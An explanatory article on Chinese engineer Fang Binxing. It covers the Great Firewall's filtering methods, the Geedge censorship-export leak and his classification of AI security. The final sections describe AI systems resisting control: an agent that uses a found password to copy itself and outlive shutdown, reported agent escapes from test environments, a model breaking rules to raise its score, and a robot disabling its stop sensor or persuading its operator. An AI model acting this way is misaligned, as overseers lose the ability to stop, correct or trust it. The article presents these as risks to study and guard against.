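# Fang Binxing on the security of artificial intelligence

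## Fang Binxing, the Great Firewall and an idea of security

Fang Binxing (方滨兴, born 1960) is a Chinese computer scientist, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. He is best known for the Great Firewall, the laws and filtering systems with which China blocks or slows access to foreign internet content, and the press in China and abroad calls him its father. In 2020 he edited 人工智能安全, a book on the dangers of artificial intelligence that appeared in English in July 2025 as *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*. Before turning to AI, Fang spent about three decades working on computer viruses, intruders and forbidden web pages.

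### Career

Fang comes from Harbin, in north-east China, and received his doctorate in computer science from the Harbin Institute of Technology in 1989. According to City University of Macau's *Academician Fang Binxing*, an official profile, he began research on defence against computer viruses that year, published a monograph on viruses in 1992 and moved on in the late 1990s to intrusion detection, which means spotting attackers from traces in network traffic. The profile also lists fast text matching among his fields. These skills transfer easily to censorship, since a program that scans traffic for the signature of an attack can scan it for a banned phrase in much the same way.

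In 1999 Fang joined the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) as deputy chief engineer, and a year later he was its chief engineer and director. The China Story's *Fang Binxing and the Great Firewall* describes the centre as "a shadowy government organisation" that took on developing key components of the firewall. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him in 2005, according to the career timeline in Global Times' *Great Firewall father speaks out* (2011). In 2007 he left the centre, became a special adviser on information security to the Ministry of Public Security, and in December took over the university in Beijing. He resigned from that post in June 2013, citing poor health. The Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Fang Binxing* (2023) lists him as senior chief scientist at China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group, and head of the department of new networks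 at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen.

### How the firewall inspects and blocks traffic

The filtering depends on regulations from 1996 that require any network connecting directly to networks abroad to do so through the state's official gateways. Traffic between China and other countries therefore passes through a few places, mainly exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where equipment can examine it.

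When someone in Chengdu types the name of a blocked site, the browser first requests the site's numerical address from a DNS server, the internet's equivalent of a telephone directory. Firewall equipment inspects the request in transit. If the name is on its list, it sends back a forged answer with a wrong address, which arrives before the real reply. The browser uses the first answer it receives, so it doesn't reach the site.

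Routers can block a user who already has the right address by discarding everything bound for it, though this may also block unrelated sites that share the address. The equipment can also look inside the data, a technique known as deep packet inspection. Encryption hides the contents of a page but usually leaves the name of the site readable in the opening message. When the equipment finds a banned name or keyword, it sends each computer a forged "reset" signal that appears to come from the other, and both close the connection. Further attempts between the same two machines may then fail for up to a few hours.

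People usually get around the firewall with a virtual private network, or VPN, which encrypts their traffic and sends it to a server abroad. The firewall then has only indirect evidence of what the traffic is: the sizes of the packets, the form of the opening exchange and how random the data look. Since about 2012 it has used this evidence to score connections and has dropped some of the packets on suspicious ones, making them too slow to use. It also sends test messages to suspect servers and blocks those whose replies match a known VPN's.

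### What Fang built

In a February 2011 interview with the state-run *Global Times*, Fang confirmed a narrower role than the nickname "Father of the Great Firewall" suggests. He said he was head designer for "key parts" of the system, which was reportedly launched in 1998 and online by about 2003. His design won, he said, because "my project was the most excellent", but he would not explain how any of it worked because that was confidential. The interview soon vanished from the newspaper's site, but VICE's *Father of Great Firewall Speaks Out, Is Promptly Censored* preserves the text.

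The Macau profile credits Fang with pioneering the idea of "national information security infrastructure" in 1999 and leading the development of its core systems. It does not mention censorship. The quoted phrase is probably the official name for work that includes the firewall, an inference based on the date and the post he held.

There are good reasons to doubt that one person designed the whole Great Firewall. It reportedly launched a year before Fang arrived at the centre, and it began scoring VPN traffic about five years after he left. In *Geedge & MESA Leak*, an analysis for the censorship-monitoring project GFW Report, Wu treats "Great Firewall" as an umbrella term for a series of systems, with separate teams for research, operations, hardware and management. So Fang was, by his own account, the chief designer of important parts of the early system, but which parts he designed remains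 secret.

### Fang's defence of filtering

Fang argued in the interview that filtering is a "common phenomenon around the world" and that about 180 countries, including South Korea and the United States, monitor the internet. This is his weakest argument, because monitoring traffic is different from blocking YouTube. The interviewer noted that he avoided comparing how much other countries censor, or what they censor.

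He was more candid about errors, conceding that the firewall often blocks a whole site because of a few sensitive words. He compared this to airport security, where passengers may not carry water on board "because our security gates aren't good enough to differentiate between water and nitroglycerin". The comparison is a fair explanation of why a filter blocks too much, but using it to justify the blocking assumes that some political speech is as dangerous as an explosive, which his critics deny.

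The argument that seems to matter most to him is about power between states. Calls for a more open internet are a soft-power threat from foreign forces, he said, and if North Korea opened its network, "other countries would get the upper hand". (Another line sometimes credited to Fang, that the firewall was "a natural reaction to something newborn and unknown", belongs to Zhang Zhi'an, a journalism scholar at Fudan University whom the same article quotes.)

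Fang set this out more systematically in a 2011 talk on the future of internet security, of which Global Voices' *China* (2011) gives an English summary. A state's sovereignty over its networks rests there on four principles:

- Independence, meaning freedom from foreign intervention in the network.
- Equality, directed against the dominance of giant carriers such as the American company Sprint.
- Self-defence, which includes a right to cut off connections that the state considers illegitimate.
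- Governance, meaning authority over unauthorised connections and access. Fang's example was Google's departure from China, after which, he implied, its service there should cease.

Some of these principles can be held without the others. A government could resent its dependence on American carriers and want a say in how the internet runs without wanting to decide what its own citizens read. Fang therefore needs a separate argument for giving governments that power, and his claim about soft power is the closest he comes to making one.

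### The objections

In December 2010 Fang opened a microblog on the portal Sina. Chinese users sent nearly 10,000 messages within three hours, few of them friendly, and he closed the account within days. Fang called the abuse "a sacrifice for my country" and likened its senders to people who insult the visa officer after a refusal. In May 2011 a student threw eggs and shoes at him during a lecture at Wuhan University. The student complained that because of Fang's work he had to pay to reach websites that ought to be free. The citizen journalist known as Zola told Index on Censorship that Fang was "an enemy of the netizen" who helps the government control information.

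In April 2016, the firewall blocked Fang's own attempt to show some South Korean websites during a lecture at his old university in Harbin. He resorted to a VPN in front of the audience, with mixed success, and Chinese internet users mocked him for it. The episode illustrates the over-blocking he had admitted to five years earlier.

Critics abroad worry more that the model is spreading. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that Beijing is equipping foreign governments to copy its authoritarian way of running the internet. Much of the evidence for this comes from a company that Fang helped found.

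### Russia and the Geedge leak

Russia is the best-known case of Fang's personal involvement abroad. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reports that he has advised other countries on online controls, "most notably Russia". Other accounts trace the connection to his relationship with Igor Shchyogolev, a former Russian communications minister who later advised President Putin on internet matters. The report that Fang gave advice falls well short of showing that he designed Russia's filters.

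Much more is documented about Geedge Networks, which was founded in 2018 with Fang as chief scientist. Wu traces its staff to a laboratory for "information content security" that Fang set up at the end of 2008. Some of the laboratory's members formed a team called MESA at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2012, and much of Geedge's talent, including its chief technology officer, came from MESA. On 11 September 2025 a hacktivist group published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and MESA. By then, a consortium of journalists and researchers had spent months studying more than 100,000 of the documents.

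InterSecLab, the digital forensics group that did much of the technical work, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify. Geedge's products inspect traffic, follow mobile subscribers in real time and apply different censorship rules to different regions. The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge appears to have replaced Sandvine in Pakistan after the United States put Sandvine, a Canadian competitor, on a sanctions list. Fang said in 2024 that Geedge was "promoting Chinese solutions and technologies globally". Neither the company nor the Chinese authorities answered the newspaper's questions about the leak.

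In a paper for the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Ablove, Walker and colleagues tested whether the firewall Geedge sells abroad also runs in China. They rebuilt the company's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, from the leaked source code and ran it on their own machines. They then looked for quirks that could identify it, such as the way it generates random numbers, and found similar deployments inside the Great Firewall, though the match is partial. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that only one of the three known systems that forge DNS answers behaves like Geedge's code. The researchers also found the code patchy and fragile, with core parts written in a programming language that offers little protection against memory errors.

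The leak also offers evidence on a question Fang raised in 2011, when he said that he kept six VPNs at home "to test which side wins" and that the firewall was lagging behind. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) studied Geedge's weekly reports on two large networks in Xinjiang, the heavily policed region in China's north-west, for January to July 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4 percent of traffic crossing the region's borders and never reached 6 percent. From this they estimate that only a few percent of people in China use a VPN. Earlier estimates ranged from 3 to 30 percent of internet users.

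Fang's side seems to be winning, though the filter isn't the only reason. People in Xinjiang have gone to prison or worse for less than using a foreign app, and many users are content with Chinese services. Batke and Edelson stress that their figures don't measure how many people would use foreign sites if they dared. For a few weeks around June 2023, WhatsApp became easier to reach, for reasons nobody has established, and its user base in the region grew by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that the number isn't small.

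### Anquan, and what network security might teach about AI

Fang works on *anquan* (安全), a Chinese word that means both "security", or protection against attackers, and "safety", or freedom from accidental or unintended harm. Network security is *wangluo anquan*, and a seat belt is an *anquan dai*, or "safety belt". Context usually makes clear which sense a speaker means, but with AI it often doesn't, because the same system can be a target for hackers and a hazard to bystanders. The English edition of Fang's book has both "safety" and "security" in its title.

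In his 2011 talk, Fang was already stretching the term "security". He divided internet security into four layers: infrastructure (such as bandwidth), operation (defence against hacking), data (privacy) and content (monitoring and filtering). This breadth lets an engineer study a failure without first deciding whether it was an attack or an accident. It is also politically useful, because nearly everyone wants protection from hackers, and putting keyword filtering under the same heading gives it some of that support.

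How far Fang's experience with networks shaped his view of AI is a matter of interpretation. In the 2011 interview and talk, he discusses networks and does not connect them to AI. Still, at least three habits from network security could plausibly carry over.

One approach to security is to assume an adversary. Fang called the contest with VPNs an "everlasting war" and attacked his own system to find its holes, which is also a sound way to test an AI system. But a self-driving car can misread a road sign without anyone attacking it, and an engineer who looks only for attackers will miss the fault.

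The firewall also relies on a boundary, and it works as well as it does because the law forces traffic through a few gateways. An AI model that anyone can download and copy has no comparable boundary, unlike a factory robot, which has a body in a known place and a power supply.

The last is to put the controller outside the thing controlled. In his 2011 talk, Fang compared the targets of security to four kinds of creature. Defence treats its target as a wild beast, to be held as if in a prison. Trust is for pets, managed with rewards and punishments, and reliability is for livestock, fenced in and well fed. Control is for children, who live at home under constant monitoring and parental guidance. Only the beast is an enemy, so Fang's scheme already had a place for things that need supervision but aren't hostile, and an AI system would fit there naturally. But parents can supervise small children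 because they are stronger and know more, and a controller of advanced AI may have neither advantage. If the controller is itself software, it can also fail, as the bugs in Geedge's gateway show.

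## The 2020 book and its three kinds of AI security

In his 2011 talk, Fang sorted internet security by layer, from bandwidth up to content. In the 2020 book, he and his co-authors sort AI security problems by whether someone uses AI to attack or defend, someone finds a weakness in the AI, or the AI harms the people around it.

### The two editions

The Publishing House of Electronics Industry in Beijing published the Chinese edition of Fang's book, 人工智能安全, in 2020. Springer published the English edition, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (378 pages, DOI 10.1007/978-981-96-9263-7), on 30 July 2025. The Chinese publisher holds the copyright in the English edition, which suggests that it is a translation, perhaps revised, rather than a new book.

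Fang's book first covers the development of AI and the AI strategies of various governments. It then introduces AI security and safety, followed by chapters called "AI for Security" and "AI Security". The rest of the book covers AI safety, ethics, "AI actants" (AI systems that can act on the world, such as robots), a "safety hoop" to restrain them, and ways of testing them. Gu and Fang devote the thirty-page last chapter, *The Future of AI Security* (2025), to what may come next.

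Fang edited the book, and at least some chapters have several authors. Gu Zhaoquan is the corresponding author of both the last chapter and the chapter on AI security, whose other authors are Wang Le, Zhang Denghui and Fang. Their affiliations are the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and Guangzhou University, and Fang holds honorary or advisory posts at both. So the book is partly the work of a research group around Fang, and a given sentence in it may not be his. It is safer to credit him with the three-part classification, because he also uses it in his own talks.

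The chapter on weaknesses in AI itself is only 20 pages long, which is surprising in a book whose editor made his name in network defence. There are about 200 pages between that chapter and the last one, and most of the topics announced for those pages concern what AI might do to people and how to restrain it.

### What the three branches mean

| English term | Chinese term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
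| AI for security | 助力安全 (*zhuli anquan*) or 赋能安全 (*funeng anquan*) | The use of AI in attack and defence, above all in computer networks |
| AI security | 内生安全 (*neisheng anquan*) | Weaknesses inside an AI system |
| AI safety | 衍生安全 (*yansheng anquan*) | Harm that an AI system causes to people or things outside it |

The two Chinese names for AI for security come from different talks and papers. One uses *zhuli*, "to help", and the other uses *funeng*, "to enable". *Funeng* is the better word because this branch includes attackers, whose AI doesn't help security in any ordinary sense. *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* (Fang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), a paper on AI-enabled cyberattacks, applies *funeng* to the attacking side. The English "AI for security" has the same drawback as *zhuli* because it sounds as if it covers only defence.

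*Neisheng* means "arising within" and is usually translated as "intrinsic" or "endogenous". *Yansheng* means "derived". Fang sometimes groups AI security and AI safety under a fourth word, 伴生 (*bansheng*, "born alongside"), for the problems that accompany a new technology even when nobody uses it for attack or defence. The grouping makes sense because a hospital that buys a diagnostic program acquires both kinds of problem, even if it never uses AI to guard its network.

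Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴), another well-known Chinese engineer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, uses *neisheng anquan* to mean nearly the opposite of what Fang means by it. Wu uses the phrase for protection that comes from the way a system is built. In his design, several differently built versions of the same component do the same job at once. The system compares their outputs, goes with the majority and replaces a version that disagrees. An attacker who knows a flaw in one version would have to make most of them give the same wrong answer at the same moment, which is much harder.

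Wu Jiangxing uses *neisheng anquan* for something a good system has, while Fang's book uses it for a set of problems. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security*, define it as the "vulnerability in AI systems" that comes from the systems' own components. Anyone who meets the phrase in a Chinese text has to check which sense the writer intends.

### Five places to look for a weakness

A fault in any part of an AI system can endanger the whole system. Gu and colleagues divide the parts into data, framework, algorithm, model and operation, and each has at least one well-known weakness.

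- **Data** are the examples from which a system learns. Suppose that an attacker slips in pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow sticker, with the label "speed limit". The trained system will read ordinary stop signs correctly and fail on those with the sticker, so a normal test is unlikely to reveal the problem.
- **The framework** is the ready-made software with which developers build AI, such as Google's TensorFlow. A later Chinese book that shares the title of Fang's, *人工智能安全*, cites a September 2020 report that the AI institute of the Chinese security company 360 had disclosed 24 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow. A hole of this kind can affect many products whose makers wrote no faulty code themselves.
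- **The algorithm** is the procedure by which the system learns and decides. Common procedures produce image classifiers that change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.
- **The model** is what training produces, essentially a very large file of numbers. A competitor can steal much of its value without ever seeing the file, by sending a paid service thousands of questions and training an imitation on the answers.
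- **Operation** is the running of the finished system. Someone who shines a laser into the camera of a moving car can blind it without touching the data, the code or the model.

The algorithm and model headings overlap. An adversarial example exploits a particular finished model, but the training procedure made that model fragile, so the problem fits under either heading. If the five headings serve as a checklist, the overlap matters little, because an inspector who checks the same fault twice loses only some time. A missing heading would be worse, and hardware has no separate heading, even though a tampered chip can corrupt a model whose data and code are sound.

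### A self-driving car under all three headings

The brakes, steering and engine of a modern car exchange messages over a small computer network. An attacker who gets in through the entertainment system may be able to send a false command to brake. A self-driving car might have a program that has learned what normal messages on this network look like and raises an alarm when something doesn't fit. This is AI for security. The term also covers an attacker's use of AI to write false messages that pass for normal.

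If somebody puts black tape on a speed-limit sign so that the 3 in 30 looks like an 8, and a car's vision system reads the limit as 80, the case belongs to AI security because somebody has exploited a weakness in the system. A similar trick worked on a real car in 2020, when researchers at the security company McAfee used a short strip of tape to make a 2016 Tesla read 35 miles per hour as 85, and the car began to accelerate.

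If our car also accelerates, cannot stop at the next crossing and injures a pedestrian, the case belongs to AI safety, because a person outside the system has been harmed.

The misread sign and the injury are parts of one accident. The best reason to put them under separate headings is that they call for different repairs. An engineer can address the weakness by training the vision system on signs with tape on them. Preventing the harm means assuming that the vision system will sometimes fail, and adding a limiter that checks the speed against a map and keeps the car from doing 80 in a residential street. The limiter also helps when mud, a software fault or a trick nobody has thought of yet causes the misreading.

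Either problem can also occur alone. The car might misread the sign on an empty road and hurt nobody. A thief might copy the car maker's model, which would hurt the company but no bystander. Self-driving lorries with no weakness could still cause harm by putting drivers out of work.

The intrusion detector could fit two categories. It belongs to AI for security because it detects attacks. But it is also an AI system, and an attacker could poison the data it learns from, which would make it a matter of AI security as well.

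### Misuse, bias and wrong goals

The car fits the classification fairly well. Misuse of AI, unfair decisions and systems that pursue the wrong goal are harder to classify.

If a swindler clones a woman's voice and phones her father for money, the fraud fits none of the three kinds well. The cloning program has no fault, which rules out AI security. The call attacks a person's trust rather than a network, so it fits AI for security only loosely. It harms someone outside the system, as AI safety requires, but it seems odd to say the AI caused the harm when a criminal chose the victim and placed the call. If the swindler instead has the same software write an email that tricks the father out of a password, the case clearly belongs to AI for security, and a classification that separates these two frauds isn't much use to the police.

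Biased decisions fall under two branches. For example, a program that ranks job applicants can learn bias, without any attacker's involvement, from an employer's past choices that favoured men. The defect in the data belongs to AI security, and the harm it causes to women who apply belongs to AI safety.

The wrong goal is, I would say, the most awkward case for the scheme.

A car rewarded in training for short journeys might learn to brake late at crossings, even though its sensors work, its code runs as written, and nobody has tampered with it. Gu and colleagues trace intrinsic security to "vulnerable parts", and a badly chosen reward isn't a vulnerable part in the usual sense. Because pedestrians are harmed, the case is classed under AI safety. But the fix is to change the reward, which is inside the system, and an engineer couldn't tell that from the heading "AI safety".

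The categories overlap because each uses a different criterion. AI for security depends on what people use the AI for, AI security on where the weakness is, and AI safety on who gets hurt. A single event can therefore fall under all three. The overlap matters little when dividing up a textbook or a research programme, because the branches need different skills. For counting accidents or assigning blame, it would be better to record the cause and the victim separately.

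### The 2018 white paper

In September 2018, before Fang's book, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a white paper that divides AI security into risks, applications and management. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives excerpts in English.

"Applications" corresponds to the defensive half of Fang's AI for security. It includes intrusion and malware detection, but CAICT also lists censoring "harmful network content" and monitoring public opinion. Whether the last two are security uses of AI depends on how broadly one defines *anquan*.

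CAICT classifies malicious uses of AI as "risks", whereas Fang groups attack and defence together. Fang's arrangement is more natural for an engineer, because a program that finds software vulnerabilities is equally useful to attackers and defenders. CAICT's arrangement suits an official who wants to promote some uses and suppress others.

The white paper lists six kinds of risk: cybersecurity, data, algorithms, information, society and the nation. It puts faults inside the AI, such as biased training data and software backdoors, in the same list as damage outside it, such as unemployment and threats to the political system. Fang clearly improves on this by separating AI security from AI safety. But CAICT's "management" covers laws, standards and staff training, which have no branch of their own in Fang's scheme.

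### The national framework

The most important official classification today is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Version 1.0 (2024) divides risks into "inherent" ones, which come from the technology, and "application" ones, which come from its use. TC260 added "derivative" risks in version 2.0 in 2025 and published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

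Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies, even though it isn't law. Wen said the main change in version 3.0 was its attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, because what they do online can now affect the physical world.

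TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) looks at first sight like Fang's scheme with one branch replaced. Its terms for inherent and derivative risks, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, are the same words Fang uses. The inherent risks also match the five parts in Gu and colleagues' chapter quite closely. The committee lists them under separate headings for models, algorithms and data, and a fourth for computing facilities and the running environment, which includes development frameworks. Version 1.0 grouped models and algorithms together.

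However, the two schemes define *yansheng* differently. TC260 uses it only for effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and for the possibility that AI escapes human control. A traffic injury is clearly a matter of AI safety under Fang's definitions, but TC260 classes it as an application risk. The table applies both sets of definitions to the same cases.

| Case | Fang's classification | Framework 3.0 |
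|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to break into a network | AI for security | Application |
| An attacker poisons training data | AI security | Inherent |
| A car misreads an altered road sign | AI security | Inherent or application |
| The car injures a pedestrian | AI safety | Application |
| A hiring program discriminates | AI security (cause), AI safety (effect) | Inherent |
| AI escapes human control | AI safety | Derivative |

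TC260 handles misuse better than Fang does. Its application class covers accidental misuse, abuse and malicious use, so voice-cloning fraud and password theft fall in the same class. The committee's treatment of bias was already less tidy in version 1.0, which listed bias both as a flaw in algorithms and data and as an ethical risk, when people use AI to sort others into groups and treat them unequally. Listing it twice is defensible, since a faulty program and deliberate discrimination need different responses.

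The committee, like Fang, has trouble classifying wrong goals. Version 3.0 lists models that break rules to finish a task under inherent risks, and mentions reports of a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. It lists agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task under application risks, although the two events are nearly the same. A complete loss of human control, which might begin this way, is a derivative risk. An official who wanted to know how well a company guards against wrong goals would have to consult all three classes.

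Some of the classification is political. TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as an inherent risk of AI, although they result from a decision made in Washington rather than a flaw in the technology. The entry is similar to Fang's 2011 complaint about dependence on American carriers, and it shows how easily the term *anquan* extends to rivalry between states.

### Who influenced whom

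There is little evidence beyond the shared vocabulary that the national framework came from Fang. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It refers to other institutes and companies only in general terms and does not mention Fang. *Neisheng* and *yansheng* are ordinary Chinese words, and Wu Jiangxing had made *neisheng anquan* familiar among security engineers. Two groups separately listing the weak points of an AI system would probably both include data, algorithms and models.

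There is firmer evidence that Fang's book borrowed from official work. What is almost certainly the second chapter of the Chinese edition, *人工智能安全*, cites CAICT's 2018 white paper and a 2019 white paper on AI security standards from TC260. Fang's co-authors therefore knew the official work, but a citation in a survey of national strategies doesn't prove that they took their classification from it. Fang's influence is easiest to document in the later book of the same title, which cites his book and a June 2020 talk, 人工智能安全之我见 ("My View of AI Security").

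## How AI could escape control, and Fang's proposed safeguards

### AI actants

AI safety, in Fang's sense, concerns harm to people and things outside an AI system. A system that can't act on the world can't do much harm of this kind, so Fang and his co-authors have a separate term, AI actants (AIA, 人工智能行为体), for AI systems that can, such as robots and self-driving cars. The Chinese word *xingweiti* (行为体) is the usual term for an "actor" in international politics, such as a state, company or armed group. "Actant" comes from literary theory and sociology and means any person or thing that plays a part in an action. Neither word implies that the machine is conscious or malicious.

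Chess illustrates why the ability to act matters more here than intelligence. Chess programs have been better than the best human players for about two decades without hurting anyone. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow gripped and broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy who, according to the organisers, had made his move too soon. The injury happened because the robot had an arm and apparently no reliable way of telling a finger from a chess piece, and the quality of its chess was irrelevant. Fang and his co-authors apply both their restraint, the "safety hoop", and their test methods to actants, so they evidently look for the danger in actants and not in intelligence by itself.

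This emphasis leaves out the harm AI can do through people. A chatbot with no robotic arms or accounts can still tell a poisoner which substance is hardest to detect. Someone can also turn a chatbot into an actant in an afternoon by connecting it to an email account and a bank account, without changing the model. An inspector therefore can't tell from the model alone whether it is an actant, and has to look at what people have connected to it.

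### Two ways to lose control

Chinese writers have no established definition of "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a study by CISS, a security policy centre at Tsinghua University. The study finds that in general use the term can mean either that a machine no longer works according to the rules or to people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it.

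Either can happen without the other. A robot arm may swing the wrong way while its stop button still works, or it may follow its program exactly but have a broken stop button that nobody will notice until they need it. A restraint like the hoop can't keep the arm from going wrong, but it should let someone stop it.

People can lose control of even a machine with little intelligence. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in a 2022 speech that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", although people had expected this to happen only when robots' intelligence came close to their own. The translation is from Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI. Zhang was talking about neural networks, the learned programs behind most current AI, which engineers find hard to control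 even when the task is simple.

### From a broken finger to a threat to humanity

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers what an AI threat to humanity would involve. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system that can handle many kinds of intellectual work. Two of the paper's seven authors are senior figures in Chinese AI: Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Gao Wen, who has directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, where Fang heads a department. The paper appeared in the same issue of the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, and in the same series on AI security, as *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks* (Fang, Shi and colleagues, 2021).

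Liu and colleagues trace the risk to three sources. One is that nobody can explain how a model reaches its decisions. If doctors don't know which factors a diagnostic program used, they can judge it only by its statistical record and can't rule out that it relied on something irrelevant. Another is unreliable algorithms and hardware. They give an example that didn't involve AI, a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for the space reserved for it.

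The remaining source, which they call the "uncontrollability of consciousness", is mostly about self-improvement. People design the first version of a system and understand it fairly well. The system then works out better rules for its own development. The improved version does this faster, and after enough rounds the result is far beyond what its designers can follow. None of these steps obviously requires consciousness. Logogram finds the paper's use of the word confusing, because in one place consciousness is a humanlike quality that researchers should develop and in another it is what lets a system evade control.

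Fang emphasizes action, which this list leaves out. This matters because a program that improves itself but controls nothing and communicates with nobody is not dangerous. Together, the two accounts suggest that the most worrying systems can do damage, make decisions that nobody can explain, and change themselves until they run without people.

A system can run out of control without having all three properties, so removing one of them is not enough to make it safe. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a small program that copied itself from computer to computer and clogged thousands of them within a day or so. Experts could soon explain what it did, and it never learned or improved, but it spread faster than people could respond. The worm was a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, but a more destructive program could spread in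 the same way. Opacity and self-improvement make a disaster more likely and harder to reverse.

The power to cause damage is harder for a dangerous AI to do without, which is a point in favour of Fang's approach. But that power needn't be physical, since a program that can transfer money can pay people to carry out physical tasks.

### The safety hoop on a factory robot

A safety hoop is a restraint attached to an actant to keep it under human control. The image will remind many Chinese readers of the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, who wears a golden band that tightens painfully when his master, a monk, recites a spell. The band restrains Monkey without changing what he wants, but using it well depends on the monk's judgement. When Monkey strikes down a demon disguised as a village girl, the monk thinks he has murdered an innocent and punishes him with the spell.

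The publisher's description of Fang's book mentions "solutions" for the hoop without giving a mechanism. Factories have long fitted robots with restraints of this general kind, however, and any hoop would have to do much the same work. In ordinary industrial practice, which may differ from Fang's design, it goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers set limits in advance on where the arm may go, how fast and with how much force.
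2. Separate sensors watch for a breach. A light curtain, for example, is a row of beams across the entrance to the robot's work area, and a person who walks in interrupts them.
3. A safety controller, which does not depend on the program that steers the arm, compares the readings with the limits.
4. If something crosses a limit, the controller slows the arm or cuts power to its motors. The brakes need electricity to stay open, so they close when the power fails.
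5. The arm stays still until a person has checked the area and reset it.

Engineers place a light curtain at a distance of at least S = K × T + C from the danger. K is the speed of an approaching person, by convention 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the total time from the broken beam to the arm's standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before it is detected. If T is half a second, K × T is 80 centimetres, and a slower brake increases that distance.

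This restraint works well because the danger is confined to a known area and the arm has a maximum speed. It doesn't matter much whether anyone can explain the arm's decisions, because the controller doesn't use them. The arm also can't make another arm. A tester can check the restraint by pushing a dummy through the beams, cutting a wire and measuring how long the arm takes to stop. Fang and his co-authors also propose ways of assessing actants, and tests like these give good evidence for a machine of this kind.

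The hoop can still fail. If the controller gets its power or instructions from the same computer as the arm, one fault may disable both. People also defeat safety devices, usually for mundane reasons. A worker whose line stops twenty times a shift because of a badly placed sensor has a strong incentive to tape over it. If the hoop reacts to everything, workers may disable it and lose its protection, but if it reacts only when disaster is certain, it will often react too late.

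Someone must also hold the control. In a factory, anyone who can reach the red button can use it, but for a million self-driving cars the holder might be the manufacturer or a ministry, acting over the network. An official could then save lives by halting every car with a newly discovered brake fault, but could also halt the cars of people on their way to a protest. A hacker with the official's password could halt all the cars at once. Fang spent much of his career on state-held controls, so it's reasonable to ask who would hold this one.

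### A software agent that can copy itself

An AI agent that orders supplies for a company acts on the world, so it is an actant by the definition above. It has no arm to brake, so its hoop would consist of permissions. For example, the company could route every order through a gateway, a separate program that refuses any payment above 5,000 yuan and any supplier not on an approved list. If the agent kept trying to get around the limits, the gateway would alert a manager, who would cancel the agent's passwords and shut down its process.

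The light curtain formula has no useful counterpart here. An agent that takes ten actions a second will take 600 in the minute a manager spends reading the alert. The gateway can stop the agent faster than the manager can, but only for breaches that someone has written down in advance. A force limit is the same for every task, but whether deleting 10,000 files is sabotage or exactly what the customer asked for depends on the task. Similarly, forty orders of 4,900 yuan may reflect a busy day or an attempt to get round the limit.

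An agent is harder to stop if it can copy itself. If it finds a password in a forgotten file, it may be able to log in to another server and start a second agent there, which would keep running after the original was shut down. How serious this is depends on where the model runs. Many agents are fairly small programs that send every question to a large model on its developer's servers. If the developer can recognise the copies, it can cut them all off at once by refusing to answer. If the agent has the model's own file and enough computing power to run it, the developer cannot cut it off this way. People who download an open model can also remove any restraints its developer added.

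In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a test environment, an enclosed set of computers meant to keep a system's actions from affecting the outside world. Such an escape requires a flaw in the enclosure and an agent capable of using it, but not a robot body or a long evolution into an independent system. A developer who waits for signs of self-evolution before taking precautions will therefore wait too long. An escape is not the same as a permanent loss of control, since people may still be able to find the agents and shut them down, but it is a reason not to rely on a single hoop, even one that looks sound.

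### An outside stop and the system's goals

The best argument for a hoop is that it works from outside the system, even when nobody understands the system's goals or can explain its decisions. A light curtain cuts the power whether the arm moved because of a broken sensor, a hacker or a badly chosen reward in training. Engineers don't have to write human values into the software, and the hoop is useful now, while researchers still disagree about how to explain or align these systems.

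The argument is strongest when danger shows up in something easy to measure, like speed or force. It's weaker for the purchasing agent, because whoever sets its limits has to know which orders are harmful, which requires some understanding of what the agent is doing. A manager could avoid this by stopping the agent at the slightest doubt, but then it wouldn't get much work done. Zhang Bo has said more generally that if people want machines to become intelligent, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", because they need some freedom and initiative.

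A system's goals also matter once it can anticipate being stopped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point in *Human Compatible*, which the later Chinese book *人工智能安全* cites. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. A factory arm can't form such a plan, but for a system that can, the hoop is an obstacle to its goal, and it may look for ways to disable the sensor or talk the operator out of pressing the button.

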